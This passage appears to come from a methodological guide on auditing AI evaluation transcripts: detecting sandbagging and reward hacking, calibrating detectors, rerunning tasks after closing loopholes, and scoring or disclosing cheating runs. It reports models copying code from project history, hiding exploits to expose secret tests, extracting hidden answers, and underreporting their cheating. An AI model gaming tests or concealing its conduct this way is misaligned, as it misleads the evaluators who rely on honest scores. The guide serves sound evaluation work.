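In the planted cases, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task. METR had another model edit out these obvious giveaways. METR also put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same procedure, so that traces of editing wouldn't identify the planted cases.

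Planted cases can still be too easy to detect. METR warns that many of its examples are obvious and that a capable model might hide its intentions better. All the sandbagging runs also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style. The contamination that Li and colleagues planted for *DualEval* was also easy to detect.

Evaluators who overestimate the detection rate will underestimate how many cases the detector missed. If a detector catches 90% of planted cases and reviewers confirm 80 natural ones, an evaluator will conclude that it missed about nine. But if it catches only half of the natural cases, it missed 80.

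Natural cases can also bias a test in a detector's favour. METR found its examples of reward hacking partly by looking for anomalous scores and searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit". A detector that uses scores or wording would do well on these runs because METR used similar signals to find them.

Errors in the labels of ordinary runs have the opposite effect. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes are benign but has not checked by hand. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs, which is almost five times the number of natural reward hacks. A perfect detector would flag all the mislabeled runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR avoided this by testing its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

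Evaluators should report results for planted and natural cases separately. Planted runs should come from the model under test and range from blatant to subtle. Evaluators can also mix some planted runs into the review without telling the reviewers, to see how many cases the reviewers miss.

### Confirming the cause by changing something

Even a careful reading of the transcript may not show whether an odd action affected the score, and asking the model is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently report their attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action AISI classified as cheating.

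Changing the suspected cause and rerunning the task gives stronger evidence. Closing a loophole that produced some of the passes should lower the score, and repairing an environment fault that produced some of the failures should raise it.

#### Closing a loophole in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues found that agents on Commit0 were copying code from the project's history. They reported the flaw to the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and scored the models again.

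| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from eight passes to three, and the other models each lost two. Two groups of 16 runs with the same underlying pass rate would differ by five or more passes about 9% of the time, so MiniMax-M2.5's drop is weak evidence by itself.

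Other evidence makes chance an unlikely explanation for MiniMax-M2.5's result. The transcripts show the agent finding the original code and copying it. OpenHands, which publishes the index the runs came from, also noted that the model had finished its tasks unusually quickly. After the change, the model's running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as we would expect if it now had to write the code itself. MiniMax-M2.1 slowed down by a similar factor.

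The case for the other three models is weaker, since a loss of two tasks could easily be random variation. The table also includes only the models that Zhong and colleagues consider affected. Scores from models that had never read the history would be a useful control, because they should stay about the same.

#### Repairing the environment in InterCode

GPT-4o's failures on InterCode had the opposite cause. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), the Transluce researchers who built Docent, added the missing software packages, and GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. The repair removed 9.4 percentage points from its original failure rate of 31.4%, so if random variation between runs was small, the missing packages caused about 30% of its apparent failures.

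A test like this works best when the evaluator changes only one thing and also reruns some unaffected tasks. It can still fail to confirm a real problem, because an agent that loses one way to cheat may find another and score about the same.

### Keep, rerun, rescore or exclude

What to do with a run depends on what the reviewers found.

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The run is unusual but sound | Keep it |
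| The environment was broken | Repair it and rerun the task for every model |
| A test or answer key was wrong | Correct it and rescore the stored answers of every model |
| The model broke a clear rule | Count the run as a failure |
| The rules didn't cover what the model did | State the rule, close the loophole and rerun the task |
| The model refused | Keep the score, but test again before concluding that the model lacks the skill |
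| The log is incomplete | Exclude the run and report how many such runs there were |

The evaluator should choose the rules for handling flagged runs before seeing how they change the results. Rerunning only the failures inflates the score. A model with a 50% chance of passing would reach 75% if each failed run were retried once, even if nothing had been wrong with the environment. If a detector flags the wordier of two models more often, reviewers who check only the flagged runs will find more of that model's violations and lower its score more.

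#### When the rules were unclear

It may not be obvious whether a model broke a rule. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server by exploiting a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted it. CAISI's instructions did not require the agent to use the specified vulnerability. They also banned looking up any additional information, although CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download and study the target's source code.

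CAISI rewrote the instructions to allow reading the source code and to warn that any other method of attack counts as a failure. The clearer instructions also reduced false positives in its transcript reviews.

CAISI advises evaluators to discard cheating runs when they are rare, and to build automatic checks that mark such runs as failures when cheating affects many tasks. Discarding runs instead of failing them makes little difference if the model cheated in three of 1,000 runs, but it can make a large difference when cheating is common.

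#### What each treatment assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones.

| | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Hard tasks | 2 | 30 | 18 |

The pass rate is 40% if cheating runs count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. The model's honest pass rate should lie between these figures, because each cheating run would have either passed or failed without cheating.

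Excluding the cheating runs gives a pass rate of 40/80 = 50%, but this gives easy tasks too much weight. They make up 60% of the remaining runs instead of half, because 18 of the 20 excluded runs were on hard tasks. The pass rates are 79% on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones, and weighting them equally gives about 43%. This still assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on others of similar difficulty, but it may have cheated because it was stuck.

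Missed cases also affect the pass rate. If reviewers found only 17 of the 20 cheating runs and counted those as failures, the other three would still count as passes, and the pass rate would be 43% instead of 40%.

#### METR's three estimates

METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

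| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gave a result far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

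A time horizon is especially sensitive to this choice because METR calculates it by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, then finding the length at which the chance is 50%. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.6. Raising the log-odds by 1 at every length, which turns a 50% chance into 73%, then multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6) ≈ 3.2. If each doubling lowers the log-odds by only 0.3, the same change multiplies the horizon by about 10. Counting cheating on long tasks as success both raises and flattens the curve, so it can make the horizon many times longer.

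METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than any of the three, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. When reasonable treatments of the flagged runs lead to such different answers, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test.

#### Updating the detector

Evaluators should remove runs with confirmed cheating from the reference and calibration sets, because leaving them in would make later cheating look more typical. They should keep valid runs that the detector flagged by mistake, since removing those would make ordinary runs seem less variable than they are and make the next threshold too strict.

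Once evaluators confirm a problem behaviour in a flagged run, they can also search for it in all the transcripts, including the unflagged ones. Zhong and colleagues added examples found with *Hodoscope* to the instructions of language-model judges on ImpossibleBench. This raised the AUROC of the weaker judges by up to 6.5 percentage points.

### What to disclose

Other people can't interpret a count of flagged runs without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A report should therefore state:

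- the reference set, the features, the detector and the threshold
- how many runs the detector flagged and how many of them people read
- the rubric, what the reviewers could see, and how well they agreed before discussing their verdicts
- the estimated precision, with a confidence interval
- how many unflagged runs people read, how many cases they found, and the upper bound on misses
- detection rates for planted and natural cases, reported separately
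- the treatment of each type of finding, and the main result under every reasonable alternative

The audit of unflagged runs is easy to leave out. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. Readers could better judge this claim if they knew how many transcripts AISI had read and how many cases it could have missed.

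CAISI also recommends publishing the transcripts, or at least those from a representative subset of tasks. The transcripts of many SWE-bench submissions were public when people discovered that agents could read future fixes in the project history, so outsiders could check how much this had affected the leaderboard. When transcripts must stay private, evaluators can still describe the test configuration and the review process. CAISI had to read other evaluators' transcripts to learn that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow it.

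Reports should also say who could change or block their conclusions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
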